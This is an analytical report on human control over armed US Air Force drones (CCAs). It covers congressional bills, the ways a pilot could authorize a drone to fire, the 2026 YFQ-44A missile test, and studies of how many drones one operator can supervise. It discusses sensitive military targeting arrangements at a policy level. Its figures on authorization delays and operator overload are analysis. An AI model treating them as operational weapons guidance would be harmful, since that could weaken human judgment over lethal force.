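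Finally, the committee would create a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A pilot's refusal of a proposed attack on a friendly jet should count as a near miss. Today, it might be recorded only in a squadron's notes. One entry wouldn't prove much, but 50 would help anyone deciding whether to remove the human, because they would show how often the human was the only thing preventing a mistake.

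The committee also wants the Pentagon to study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". The study wouldn't restrict CCAs, but it could show whether pilots can still identify targets themselves after years of accepting the software's identifications. Another clause bans AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, which doesn't affect a CCA armed with conventional AIM-120 missiles.

### The House version

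The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on June 5, the day Trump signed NSPM-11. Section 1513 would tell the Pentagon to update its policies, including the directive, but would leave most of the content to the department. According to the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the new policies must set requirements for approval, oversight, testing, human involvement, auditability, operational use and "rapid revalidation". The Pentagon could satisfy the item on human involvement by requiring only that a commander authorize a mission before takeoff, which is much less than the Air Force has promised.

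The House text covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a list of examples that includes "engagement recommendation". That clearly includes CCA software that proposes a target for a pilot to approve, even when the aircraft is semi-autonomous. The House text would regulate part of what CSIS wants regulated without relabeling the software as a weapon.

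Whenever the Air Force changed its mission autonomy software, it would need a quick way to confirm that the new version still behaved safely. "Rapid revalidation" could help if it repeated the tests that the change might have affected, but it could hurt if it treated the old approval as enough. The summary doesn't set a standard for distinguishing the two.

The two committees are closer on incidents. Section 1501 of the House bill would set up a program to report, track, analyze and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development through operation. Because the program would cover testing as well as combat, it could include the kind of unexpected turn that Search saw on an early CCA software flight. The duty to correct problems goes beyond keeping a database and would also cover a weakness that a tester found before it caused any harm.

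Only the Senate committee's version contains detailed limits that could restrict a CCA more tightly than the Air Force's promise as soon as they took effect. The House version would add tighter restrictions only if the Pentagon chose strict requirements, or if the bill's incident program exposed a problem that the Air Force then had to fix.

### Where the bills stood in December

The House first voted down the rule for debating its bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A later edition reports that the House had since taken the bill up and adopted amendments. In the Senate, a motion to end debate on whether to take up the committee's bill failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784*. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put "robust guardrails" into the final act,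 in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released a final version of the FY2027 defense authorization act. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes a 4,110-page bill that includes House-Senate agreements on funding and much unrelated legislation. The House Rules Committee planned to meet on the bill the next day, but the Senate wanted to combine it with other measures, including one to keep the government funded after December 11, so the two chambers had not agreed on how to pass it.

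The negotiators may have changed or dropped the committees' clauses on autonomy. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading in the first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, mentions the directive or human judgment over weapons. This is weak evidence of what happened to the clauses, because the House committee put its own provision in Title XV, on cyberspace. The bill had not become law as of December 8. The Air Force could still change its promise about CCAs without violating any of the proposed clauses.

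## Ways for a pilot to authorize an uncrewed aircraft to fire

Neither the directive nor the bills in Congress specify what a pilot must see or press before a CCA fires. Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, who worked on Air Force plans and programs, gave an early description at a 2022 Pentagon roundtable that DefenseScoop covered. He imagined a pilot going through the potential targets and telling the drone "live, live, die". The drone would leave the first two alone and destroy the third.

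According to Major General Scott Jobe, who oversaw requirements at Air Combat Command, officials wanted the drone to take off, land, fly in formation and handle its own routing. The pilot would direct it through mission planning and broad "behavioral commands" instead of a stick and throttle. To attack, the pilot would designate a particular track, probably by touching a screen or pressing a button, and the drone would then engage it. Jobe compared the drone to an extension of the fighter's weapons bay. The Air Force had not yet designed the display, and Jobe expected "a whole lot of work" on it in 2023.

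The two generals describe human consent at different points. Kunkel said a person would consent "to weapons coming off an airplane", which suggests a decision at the moment of release. In Jobe's version, the pilot consents by choosing the target, and the drone could then take several minutes to reach a firing position and launch. Jobe also said there would be "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future", but in his example nothing happens until the pilot picks a track, so he probably didn't mean that the drone would attack unless a human stopped it.

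"Live, live, die" also leaves open what the drone should do about a fourth aircraft that the pilot hasn't mentioned. If the drone needs the pilot's consent to fire, it leaves that aircraft alone until the pilot decides otherwise, but if it needs only the absence of a veto, it attacks unless the pilot objects in time.

Jobe thought pilots might also have to approve some "non-kinetic" attacks, such as jamming, because a mistake with one could do as much harm as a missile. That would be stricter than the directive, which exempts autonomous jamming. He said pilots would designate targets this way "at least early on", so the practice might later change.

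### Five kinds of permission

A pilot could authorize an attack in at least five ways. The Air Force has not published the messages a CCA receives or how long each step takes, so the data and delay entries below are estimates of what each scheme would need on a working link. The categories follow from the directive's definitions.

| Scheme | What the operator does | What the link carries | Delay | If the picture changes after consent | Likely category |
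| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent to each shot | Approves a release against a named target when the aircraft is ready to fire | A request and evidence one way, a yes or no the other | Several seconds, just before the shot | Little can change before release | Semi-autonomous |
| One designated target | Marks one track | The track's number, position and velocity, with the time | No wait for the pilot at the shot, but perhaps minutes of flying first | The pilot cancels, or the order expires | Semi-autonomous |
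| A designated group | Marks several tracks | A list of tracks and a limit on missiles | No wait for the pilot between shots | The pilot removes a target or cancels; newcomers stay off the list | Semi-autonomous |
| Area, time and target type | Sets limits, possibly before takeoff | Boundaries, start and end times, target descriptions | No wait for the pilot once the permission starts | The aircraft applies the same limits to new arrivals | Autonomous |
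| Attack unless vetoed | Watches proposals and stops bad ones | A proposal, evidence and a countdown; a reply only to stop the attack | The length of the countdown | The pilot can veto until the countdown ends | Autonomous, operator-supervised |

The radio signal's travel time causes almost none of the delay. The signal covers 100 kilometers in a third of a millisecond, and a relay through satellites in low orbit usually adds tens of milliseconds. Sending evidence takes much longer. An order to attack a track might fit into 100 bytes, while an infrared picture of the target might need 100 kilobytes. On a link that carries 100 kilobits a second, the order would arrive in eight milliseconds and the picture in eight seconds.

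Sending the pilot a label ("hostile fighter") without the picture saves bandwidth and demands less of the pilot's attention. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said in December 2026 that choosing what to shoot should be a "largely intuitive decision", according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). A simple display could make the decision easier, but the pilot would still need some way to check a label that looked wrong.

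**Consent to each shot** gives the pilot the latest information and most clearly fits both Kunkel's description and the Air Force's present promise. But the aircraft has to hold its fire while it waits for consent. If the CCA and its target are closing at a combined 550 meters a second, a ten-second wait brings them 5.5 kilometers closer, which may put the CCA within range of the enemy's missiles.

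The request must also identify the target. If a pilot approved a "ready to fire" request without knowing the target, the software would have selected it. The Air Force could truthfully say that a human had decided to release the weapon, but the CCA would still have been acting autonomously by the directive's definition.

**Designating one target** lets the CCA fire at the best moment without asking again. The two aircraft must agree on which object the pilot has marked, which can be difficult because each may keep its own list of tracks. Suppose two enemy jets fly one behind the other, two kilometers apart, at 300 meters a second. The pilot marks the leader, but the position in the message is four seconds old. The leader has since moved 1.2 kilometers, and the second jet is now 800 meters from the marked point. Software that attacked the aircraft nearest that point would pick the wrong one.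 The message therefore needs to include the target's velocity and the time of the measurement, so the CCA can estimate the leader's current position.

The CCA should also report which track it has accepted and roughly when it will fire. The pilot could then catch a mismatch and know how long they had to cancel. Cancellation is only reliable before release, since a missile in flight may still find a target by itself.

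An expiry time on the permission to fire would help if the pilot became distracted. With a 30-second limit, a target flying at 300 meters a second could travel nine kilometers before the CCA needed new permission. A shorter limit would keep the decision more current but require more messages, and the permission might run out just as the aircraft reached a good firing position. A limit of either length would let software check compliance with the directive's rule about keeping to the operator's intended time.

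**Designating a group** saves the pilot from repeating the same order, but one mistake can then affect several aircraft. If the pilot marks four jets and one is friendly, the pilot needs a quick way to remove that jet and keep the other three. In Kunkel's terms, the pilot could change one "die" to "live". The message should also specify how many missiles the CCA may fire. Otherwise, a pilot who meant to permit attacks on any two of the four could find that the CCA attacks them all.

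**Permission by area, time and target type** is most useful when enemies appear faster than a pilot can mark them. The uncrewed aircraft can act at once because the human has already decided what kind of target to attack. But the pilot can't have examined aircraft that arrive later. During a 20-minute permission, an airliner flying at 250 meters a second could enter the area from 300 kilometers away. Its survival would depend on how well the software distinguished airliners from bombers, unless someone noticed the airliner and changed the permission.

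A commander could use the same kind of limits to restrict a pilot's choices. The CCA might attack only a track the pilot had marked, and only while that track stayed inside the permitted area. The CCA would then be semi-autonomous, because the limits would narrow the pilot's selection instead of replacing it. General White's phrase about running the firing sequence "within pilot-defined parameters" could describe either version, so it's unclear from the phrase whether the pilot or the aircraft selects the target.

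Under **attack unless vetoed**, the aircraft fires at the end of a countdown unless the pilot stops it. The display looks similar to the one used for consent to each shot, since both show the pilot a proposed target to judge. But if the pilot is busy or has fainted, or the display is broken, the attack goes ahead, whereas an aircraft that needs consent would not fire. If the countdown lasts ten seconds and the infrared picture takes eight seconds to arrive, the pilot has two seconds to look at it.

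Designers could start the countdown only after the fighter confirmed that the picture was on the screen. They could also have the CCA cancel the attack if radio contact failed. Both measures would make the veto more useful, but the CCA would still be autonomous under the directive. Relying on a veto would also break the Air Force's promise, since a human who does nothing has not decided to release a weapon in any ordinary sense.

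For long-range attacks, the best compromise seems to be for the pilot to authorize each target individually, with the authorization expiring after a short time. This takes the pilot a few seconds, and the CCA can still control when it fires. If the aircraft loses the target, or the target starts to behave differently, the aircraft can request authorization again. A pilot veto or permission to fire within an area makes more sense for last-second defense against missiles.

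### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defense crews already work under standing orders that limit when they may fire. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* describes three of them. Under "weapons hold," crews may fire only when they are under attack or have a formal order. Under "weapons tight," they may fire only at targets they have confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons free," they may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

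In U.S. Air Force doctrine, this weapons control status is one of three tools that the commander of an area's air defense uses to manage the battle. The commander can delegate authority over it to the tactical level. A pilot directing a CCA might therefore receive the order setting the status from someone else, such as a controller on a radar plane, and would have to keep every attack within its limits.

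"Tight" and "free" specify how much evidence of identity a shooter needs, not whether a person or a machine selects the target. The three orders are therefore not a scale of human control, even though "hold" resembles consent to each shot and "free" resembles an autonomous weapon. A CCA under weapons free would still be semi-autonomous if it attacked only the tracks its pilot marked, while one under weapons tight would be autonomous if its software confirmed that an aircraft was hostile and attacked without a person's approval.

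The difference between "tight" and "free" matters most for unknown aircraft. If a jet doesn't answer the coded query and nobody has other evidence of who is flying it, the pilot may order the CCA to shoot under weapons free, provided the other rules of engagement allow it, but not under weapons tight. A human makes the decision in both cases, but a friendly jet with a broken transponder is in much more danger under weapons free.

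Engineers could build the orders into a CCA as a check on its pilot. Under weapons tight, the software could block an attack on any track still labeled "unknown", even if the pilot had marked it. This would catch a pilot touching the wrong symbol by mistake. It would not have saved the two Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994, because the F-15 pilots would presumably have labeled the helicopters hostile.

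Weapons hold is awkward for an uncrewed aircraft because it allows firing in self-defense. A crew can decide that it is under attack and fire back, but for a CCA either the software or a distant operator must make that judgment. If the software makes it and then fires, the aircraft has selected its own target even under the strictest of the three orders. The Air Force could prevent this by letting a CCA under weapons hold fire only on an operator's order, but it might then lose some aircraft that could have defended themselves.

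Any change to the order must also reach the aircraft. If a commander switched from weapons free to weapons tight because friendly jets were returning, a CCA that had lost its link would keep following the looser order. Its designers could prevent this by giving weapons free an expiry time, after which the aircraft reverted to weapons tight or hold.

### What F-22 pilots have commanded in flight

Companies and the Air Force have tested parts of this arrangement with the MQ-20, General Atomics' stand-in for a CCA. In trials in October 2025 and February 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 in flight. According to public accounts, neither trial involved a real weapon.

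The first test took place on October 21, 2025, over the Nevada Test and Training Range. Each aircraft carried an L3Harris software-defined radio (General Atomics, *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test*, 2025). The pilot used a tablet connected through the F-22's GRACE module, a computer that makes it easier to add new software to the jet. The companies paid for the flight. Lockheed Martin (2025) reported that the pilot sent "control directions" to the drone but did not list them. A General Atomics spokesman told TWZ that the mission was "hypothetical".

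The companies doubt that a tablet is the right long-term interface. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had flown in a jet with one, said it was "really hard to fly the airplane", even before managing its weapons and thinking about a drone. John Clark, then head of Lockheed's advanced projects division, said touch controls might be the fastest way to begin experiments but might not be "the end state". A tablet is likely to be even less convenient when the pilot has to study a target before approving an attack.

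The February 2026 trial, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, came closer to combat. The pilot used Autonodyne's Bashi interface to send commands over a tactical data link. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) lists the commands as tactical maneuvers, waypoint changes, combat air patrol, and "airborne threat engagement tasks". Military Times (2026) reported that the drone only simulated its engagements. General Atomics also described a "live engagement" between the two jets, apparently meaning their exchange of commands in flight.

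It is unclear from these accounts which kind of permission the pilot gave. An "engagement task" could have been an order to attack one marked track or a general instruction to deal with threats on patrol. General Atomics' president said that the software used the drone's sensors to "make independent decisions" and also carried out commands from the F-22. If those decisions included choosing a target, the trial was a rehearsal of an autonomous attack, but if they covered only how to fly the intercept, the trial was much closer to what Jobe described.

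Two other MQ-20 flights tested ways of gathering and sharing information that a pilot might need before consenting. On February 24, 2026, a drone tracked aircraft with an infrared sensor without turning on a radar, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026). Leaving the radar off helps the drone stay hidden, but an infrared sensor directly measures only a target's direction, so the software had to estimate the range. A pilot who relied on that estimate would need to know how uncertain it was. The company also reported an "engagement" through its own TacPad interface but did not specify what the operator approved.

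The other flight, which the company announced in May, linked an airborne MQ-20 to an F-35 on the ground through low-orbit satellites. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026), the F-35's pilot used a tablet to order maneuvers and change waypoints. The drone sent back tracks from ADS-B, the position signal that airliners and many other aircraft broadcast. Those tracks could help a pilot avoid marking an airliner as a target, although a missing signal wouldn't prove that an aircraft was hostile.

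The public record contains no case of a fighter pilot ordering a CCA to release a live weapon. Air Force Materiel Command reported that a YFQ-44A fired a missile in July 2026, but no crewed fighter had controlled a CCA in flight by then. A crewed fighter first did so that October, and the combat tasks in that flight were simulated, according to D'Urso.

Pilots may also have to relearn what their orders do when the Air Force changes the software. Brigadier General David Epperson, commander of the service's Warfare Center, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that experiments would show how changes to mission autonomy affect both the CCA and the pilot directing it. One company's software might fire almost immediately after a pilot marked a target, while another's might fly on for a minute to get a better shot. The pilot would press the same button in both cases but have much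 longer to cancel in the second.

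## The 2026 live missile firing by the YFQ-44A

On July 10, 2026, a YFQ-44A over California's Mojave Desert fired an AIM-120 after an operator ordered it to attack. This was the first missile shot from a US CCA. The date comes from *Test phase* (2026), an official U.S. Air Force photo caption. The service announced the shot five days later.

### From training rounds to a live shot

On February 23, General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, announced that the YFQ-44A was flying with an inert AIM-120, the first stage of the test program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* identifies the rounds as Captive Air Training Missiles, which stay attached to the aircraft throughout the flight. Engineers used them to check that the airframe could carry the load, still handled properly, and was compatible with the weapon.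 According to Everstine's *U.S. Air Force Begins Weapons Tests On CCAs* (2026), Anduril planned to follow these flights with a live shot, then autonomous missions by several aircraft together, and then flights with crewed fighters.

Testers next checked the data link between the aircraft and the weapon. Before launch, a CCA must send the missile data on the target its operator intended. If the operator orders an attack on one track and the missile receives the coordinates of another, the shot is not the one the operator authorized. The U.S. Air Force says these checks ensured that the YFQ-44A executed operator commands precisely "in a simulated environment". It has not published how many commands the testers sent or what counted as precise.

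The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base for the July shot. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes the fullest account, from Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president. He said that Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator "tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and the aircraft fired "as instructed". This resembles the scheme in which a pilot designates one target and the aircraft attacks it. But Shushnar didn't say how long the aircraft flew between the order and the launch, or whether the operator had to consent again before it fired.

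Neither Anduril nor the Air Force has identified the operator or said where the operator was. The most likely place is a ground station. It was almost certainly not a fighter, since no crewed fighter controlled a CCA in flight until October. Shushnar called the shot a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which in drone operations usually means commands travel through a satellite or another relay. If he meant that, the operator could have been far from the desert. He may instead have meant that the simulated target was too far away to see. A radio on the ground can reach an aircraft at 10,000 meters from about 400 kilometers away if no mountains block the signal, so distance alone wouldn't have required a relay.

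The Air Force hasn't defined "digital target" either, but the accounts agree that it was simulated. Testers created a track with a position, speed and course, and the YFQ-44A treated it as an aircraft. Wilsbach told Breaking Defense that the missile left the aircraft and "was tracking the target". An AIM-120 can track a simulated target while it relies on data-link corrections, but the radar in its nose would have nothing to detect at the end of the flight unless testers fed it artificial echoes. Wilsbach declined to give more details, citing operational security.

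Accounts also differ on whether the missile carried an explosive warhead. In Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), a service spokesperson calls the missile inert. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) points to yellow and brown bands on the missile in the official photo, which normally mark an explosive warhead and rocket fuel. The spokesperson is probably the better source, because the photo is too poor even to show which AIM-120 variant it was. Either way, the aircraft had to carry out a real launch, because a missile with an inert warhead still has a live motor.

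The YFQ-42A made the second shot in November. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that it took place over the Navy's China Lake range in California, also against a digital target. The preparation was similar, although the Air Force release that Rogoway quotes includes the checks on operator commands in the flights with inert missiles and does not mention a simulated environment. As of early December, the Air Force had announced no other live shots by the program's aircraft.

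Other drones had already fired at real targets. Trevithick reports that Turkey's Kizilelma launched two missiles in late 2025, one of them at a physical target drone, and that an Australian MQ-28 hit a jet-powered target drone soon afterward. Those tests provide more evidence about whether a drone's missile can find and hit an aircraft, but not necessarily about human control, which depends on what the operator had to decide.

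### "Will not autonomously employ" and "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters"

In the July release, the Air Force promises that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons". Two sentences later, the release quotes General Dale White, who says the tests show that these aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Taken literally, White's statement conflicts with the promise because it reports autonomous weapon employment as an achievement.

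The promise and White's sentence are consistent if "employ" in the promise means deciding to use a weapon, while the "employment sequence" in White's sentence is the work that follows that decision, from flying to a firing position to releasing the missile. Shushnar's account supports this reading. Of the eight steps in a missile shot, detection and tracking had produced a track before the operator acted. Identification was trivial because the testers had invented the target. The operator authorized the attack and, as far as outsiders can tell, also selected the target. The aircraft then handled the release. The last paragraph of the press release also supports this reading. It says the Air Force intends to field "semi-autonomous" systems, which under the directive attack only what an operator has selected. But the Air Force doesn't use these terms carefully, and its photo caption for the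 July 10 flight calls the YFQ-44A an "autonomous aircraft".

White's statement about what the aircraft can do and the promise about what it will do could also be consistent in a less reassuring way. A CCA might be able to find and attack targets by itself inside a set area, with only Air Force policy preventing it from doing so.

Whether an actual shot would keep the promise depends on the parameters, which the Air Force hasn't published. The examples below are hypothetical.

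| Parameter | A setting that keeps the promise | A setting that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | One track that the pilot has marked | Any aircraft that the software labels hostile |
| Number of missiles | One | As many as the software thinks the target needs |
| Time of launch | Within 30 seconds of the order | At any time before the aircraft returns to base |
| Condition for firing | The missile can reach the target | The target seems about to attack |
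| If the radar loses the target | Cancel the attack | Attack whatever best matches it later |

Who chooses the target matters most. If the software does, the pilot has decided only that some weapon may be released at something. The condition for firing also matters, but is easier to overlook. Fighter computers already calculate whether a missile can reach a target, but determining whether an aircraft is about to attack requires judging someone's intentions. If a CCA fired because its software classified an aircraft as about to attack, the software would be making the decision that the promise reserves for a human, even if the pilot had already marked the target.

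The number of missiles is harder to judge. A pilot who orders two missiles at one target has decided on both. But if the software adds a second missile because the first appears to have missed, it has made a new decision, and the promise applies to that missile too because it covers the release of "any" weapon. There is no natural place to set the time limit. Thirty seconds is clearly acceptable, but several hours is too long because the pilot's reasons for the attack may no longer hold.

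The Air Force has promised only that a human will decide on weapon releases, so parameters that can only prevent a shot don't conflict with that promise. Such parameters might stop the aircraft from firing outside a certain area, or when a friendly aircraft is too close to the target. The aircraft would be acting on its own, but only to withhold a weapon. If White's parameters are mostly of this kind, there is little tension between his statement and the promise.

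Horowitz argues that a commander's advance permission can satisfy the directive, but this argument is weaker when applied to the Air Force's promise. If permission for an area counted as a human decision to release each weapon, a CCA could pick its own targets and still comply with the words "will not autonomously employ weapons", so the promise would exclude almost nothing.

Even with narrow parameters, the operator might not keep command "at all times", which is the rest of the promise. For example, a pilot might mark one target, see a few seconds later that it is friendly, and find that the aircraft no longer accepts a cancellation. The pilot would have made the original decision but lost command before the missile was released. The settings would have to let the pilot cancel until the moment of release.

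White's word "pilot" also complicates the claim. The July operator may well have been a pilot by training, but was probably on the ground directing one aircraft. In combat, a mission planner might load some of the settings before takeoff, and a fighter pilot might inherit them without having chosen any. The aircraft could then act within parameters that were not "pilot-defined" in a meaningful sense.

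### How the promise grew between February and July

The Air Force made a narrower commitment in February, when it announced the flights with inert missiles. Its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* states, "Throughout development and testing, a human retains authority over weapons release decisions." By July, the service said that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator".

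The most obvious change is that the July commitment has no end date, whereas the February one covered a phase that ends when the aircraft enters service. The February wording didn't mean that human authority would end then, but it would have allowed the Air Force to change the arrangement without breaking its commitment. General Scott Jobe's remarks in 2022 about pilots designating targets "at least early on" had also left room for change.

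The human's role is different too. In February "a human" kept "authority over" decisions, which could include decisions made by someone else, or by software under that human's rules. In July the decision itself belonged "exclusively" to the operator. A commander who authorized a CCA before takeoff to hunt for bombers could claim to have kept authority over its weapons, but could hardly say that an operator had made each decision to fire. The requirement that the operator keep command at all times was also new in July.

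The February wording may have been narrow only because its subject was narrow. The announcement was about training rounds that could not be fired, and officials stressed that the work was "not operational employment". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a broader remark from the same day, that the weapons would be employed as they would be on a crewed aircraft. By July the Air Force had ordered both CCAs into production and was announcing that one had fired a missile. A statement limited to testing would have raised the question of what would happen after testing ended.

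The change in wording is weak evidence of a change in policy, and the Air Force hasn't described it as one. The wording still matters for holding the Air Force to what it said, because a CCA that chose its own targets in combat in 2030 would violate the July sentence but not the February one.

### What the shots can show about human control

In the July firing, an operator ordered an attack and the order led to the launch of a real missile. The live shot was useful because a simulated release can't reveal every fault in the hardware that carries an order to the weapon. Human control also requires the aircraft to hold its fire when it should, which is harder to achieve, and the public accounts describe no test of that.

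In such a test, an operator could give an order to fire and cancel it a second before launch, or let it expire. Testers could also make the target vanish and bring up a different aircraft nearby, or break the link just after the order arrived. In each case a good result might be that the aircraft doesn't fire, which is harder to publicize than a launch. The testers may have run some of these trials during the simulated checks on operator commands, but the Air Force hasn't said so.

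Two successes are also weak evidence of how often an aircraft would get an order wrong. A CCA that mishandled one order in 20 would pass two tests in a row about 90 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100, testers need about 300 trials without an error, and nobody will fire that many missiles for this purpose. White gives a better justification for the shot, saying it let the Air Force "validate our digital integration models with actual data". If a simulator predicts a real launch accurately, engineers can have more confidence in the thousands of launches they simulate. But those simulations would test the software of 2026, which the Air Force may well replace. In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Shield AI was developing the YFQ-44A's mission autonomy software, while Shushnar says Anduril's own Lattice received the July track.

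The operator in the July test had no enemy to identify. In combat, the hardest part of the decision is often judging whether an unknown aircraft is hostile, but the testers had settled that before takeoff. With a digital target, testers could add simulated airliners and friendly jets, give the operator misleading evidence, and measure how often the operator approves the wrong attack, without endangering anyone. That would be a better way to study human judgment than shooting at a real drone over an empty range.

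No one has reported that testers jammed the links or tried to deceive the software. The Air Force chose secluded airspace, where the operator could expect a clear connection. The operator had only one CCA to direct and could watch a single track for as long as the test plan allowed. In October, the F-22 pilot also directed only one CCA, D'Urso reported.

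## One pilot supervising several armed aircraft

The F-22 pilot who directed a CCA in October 2026 supervised only one, but the Air Force wants each fighter to lead several. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, recommended six or seven. General Kunkel said in January 2025 that fairly simple software had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use larger teams effectively.

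Kunkel was talking about directing the aircraft in general. Deciding whether each one should fire is harder to scale to more aircraft, because the Air Force has promised that a human will make every such decision. Better software can fly more aircraft, but under that promise it can't make any of those decisions for the pilot.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, defined it for robots. A person can handle more of them if each can go longer without attention and needs less of it at a time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

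number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably on its own. Interaction time is how long the person needs to understand what the machine requires, decide what to do and send the command.

Suppose, for illustration, that a CCA can fly usefully for 60 seconds between commands and that each command takes its pilot 15 seconds. While one CCA flies on its own, the pilot can command four others before the first needs attention again. The pilot can therefore supervise an estimated five aircraft (60 / 15 + 1).

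That is a ceiling, because it assumes that every aircraft gets attention the moment it needs it. In practice an aircraft may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time:

number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each CCA in the example waits 15 seconds, the estimate drops to 60 / 30 + 1, or three. Waiting time also tends to increase with team size, since each extra aircraft can lengthen the queue.

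Neither formula accounts for the time the pilot spends flying the fighter. Five CCAs that each need 15 seconds of attention in every 75 would keep the pilot busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that limit leaves 52.5 seconds of each 75-second cycle, enough for three CCAs. If flying the fighter takes 25 of those seconds, the remaining 27.5 are enough for only one.

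Published estimates vary widely for the same reason. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of people monitoring automated road vehicles, notes that researchers have put the limit anywhere from two to 12 vehicles, largely because some tasks require much more interaction than others. Search, the CCA test pilot, says a person landing the jet with a joystick can fly only one, while a person managing patrols in fixed areas could handle hundreds.

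Fan-out is a risky target for an armed aircraft because interaction time includes the time a pilot spends thinking. If the pilot in the example spent five seconds on each command instead of 15, the estimate would rise from five aircraft to 13. The formula does not distinguish between time saved by a better display and time saved because the pilot stopped checking the evidence.

### When several aircraft need a decision at once

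An average also does not show how unevenly the work arrives. The formula treats the machines as independent, but CCAs flying together will often need decisions at the same time, because one enemy formation coming into range can give all of them a target. A CCA on patrol can usually wait for its next instruction, while one with an enemy fighter in range may have only a short time to fire.

Suppose, again for illustration, that each decision takes ten seconds and the chance to fire lasts 30 seconds. A pilot who receives four requests at once, even after a quiet half hour, can answer only three in time, at 10, 20 and 30 seconds. The fourth answer would come ten seconds too late. If the pilot takes five seconds to notice the requests, only two answers arrive in time.

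The pilot may have few decisions to make. Four CCAs with two missiles each can take at most eight shots, so at ten seconds per shot the pilot needs at most 80 seconds of judgment in the whole mission, plus time for any requests the pilot refuses. But if most of the requests come within the same half minute, the pilot won't have ten seconds for each.

A pilot could answer six requests to fire in 30 seconds by spending five seconds on each. The aircraft's records would show that a human had approved every shot, and the Air Force could say it had kept its promise, but each target would have received half the attention of a ten-second review. A pilot who refuses to hurry will leave some requests unanswered, and so will miss chances to fire and may lose an aircraft.

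### What operators did in simulations

Mary Cummings, an engineer who once flew Navy fighters, has studied controllers of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a person can redirect in flight. The controllers tracked each missile's position, timing and fuel, chose which missile to send to a new target, and handled messages. In an experiment on this kind of task, 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing other work. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline with 17 aircraft compared with 10 or 11.

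Sixteen CCAs would probably be much harder to supervise than 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles. A Tomahawk flies a planned route toward a target on the surface, and its controller sits at a console. A CCA's target can turn to evade it, and the pilot supervising it is also flying an aircraft and may have to maneuver at the same time.

Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment was closer to the CCA's job. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defenses. The researchers gave them one of four displays. The simplest was a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Each session compressed a strike of several hours into 30 minutes and included seven or 13 events that required the operator to change the plan.

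The longest delays occurred when a drone needed attention and the operator didn't realize it. These averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and sending a solution and 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays into the formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36 percent with the display that required only a veto from the operator, and by as much as 67 percent with the other displays.

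One display highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes to spread out the work. This advice made matters worse because operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other kinds of work.

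The delays that nobody noticed are the most worrying result for a CCA pilot. A CCA can alert the pilot when it needs permission to fire, but not when its software has confused two tracks and is about to attack the wrong one, because the software hasn't detected the error. The pilot has to find that mistake by checking the aircraft, and has less time to check each one as their number grows.

More recent simulations have put fighter pilots in charge of CCAs. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCAs. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience. Each person flew four missions against enemy air defenses and had to attack real targets while leaving decoys alone.

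Software combined data from the CCAs' sensors into a confidence score for each of the five contacts in a mission. Under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the data from each CCA to check the score. In some missions, Scielzo and Lin deliberately made scores wrong.

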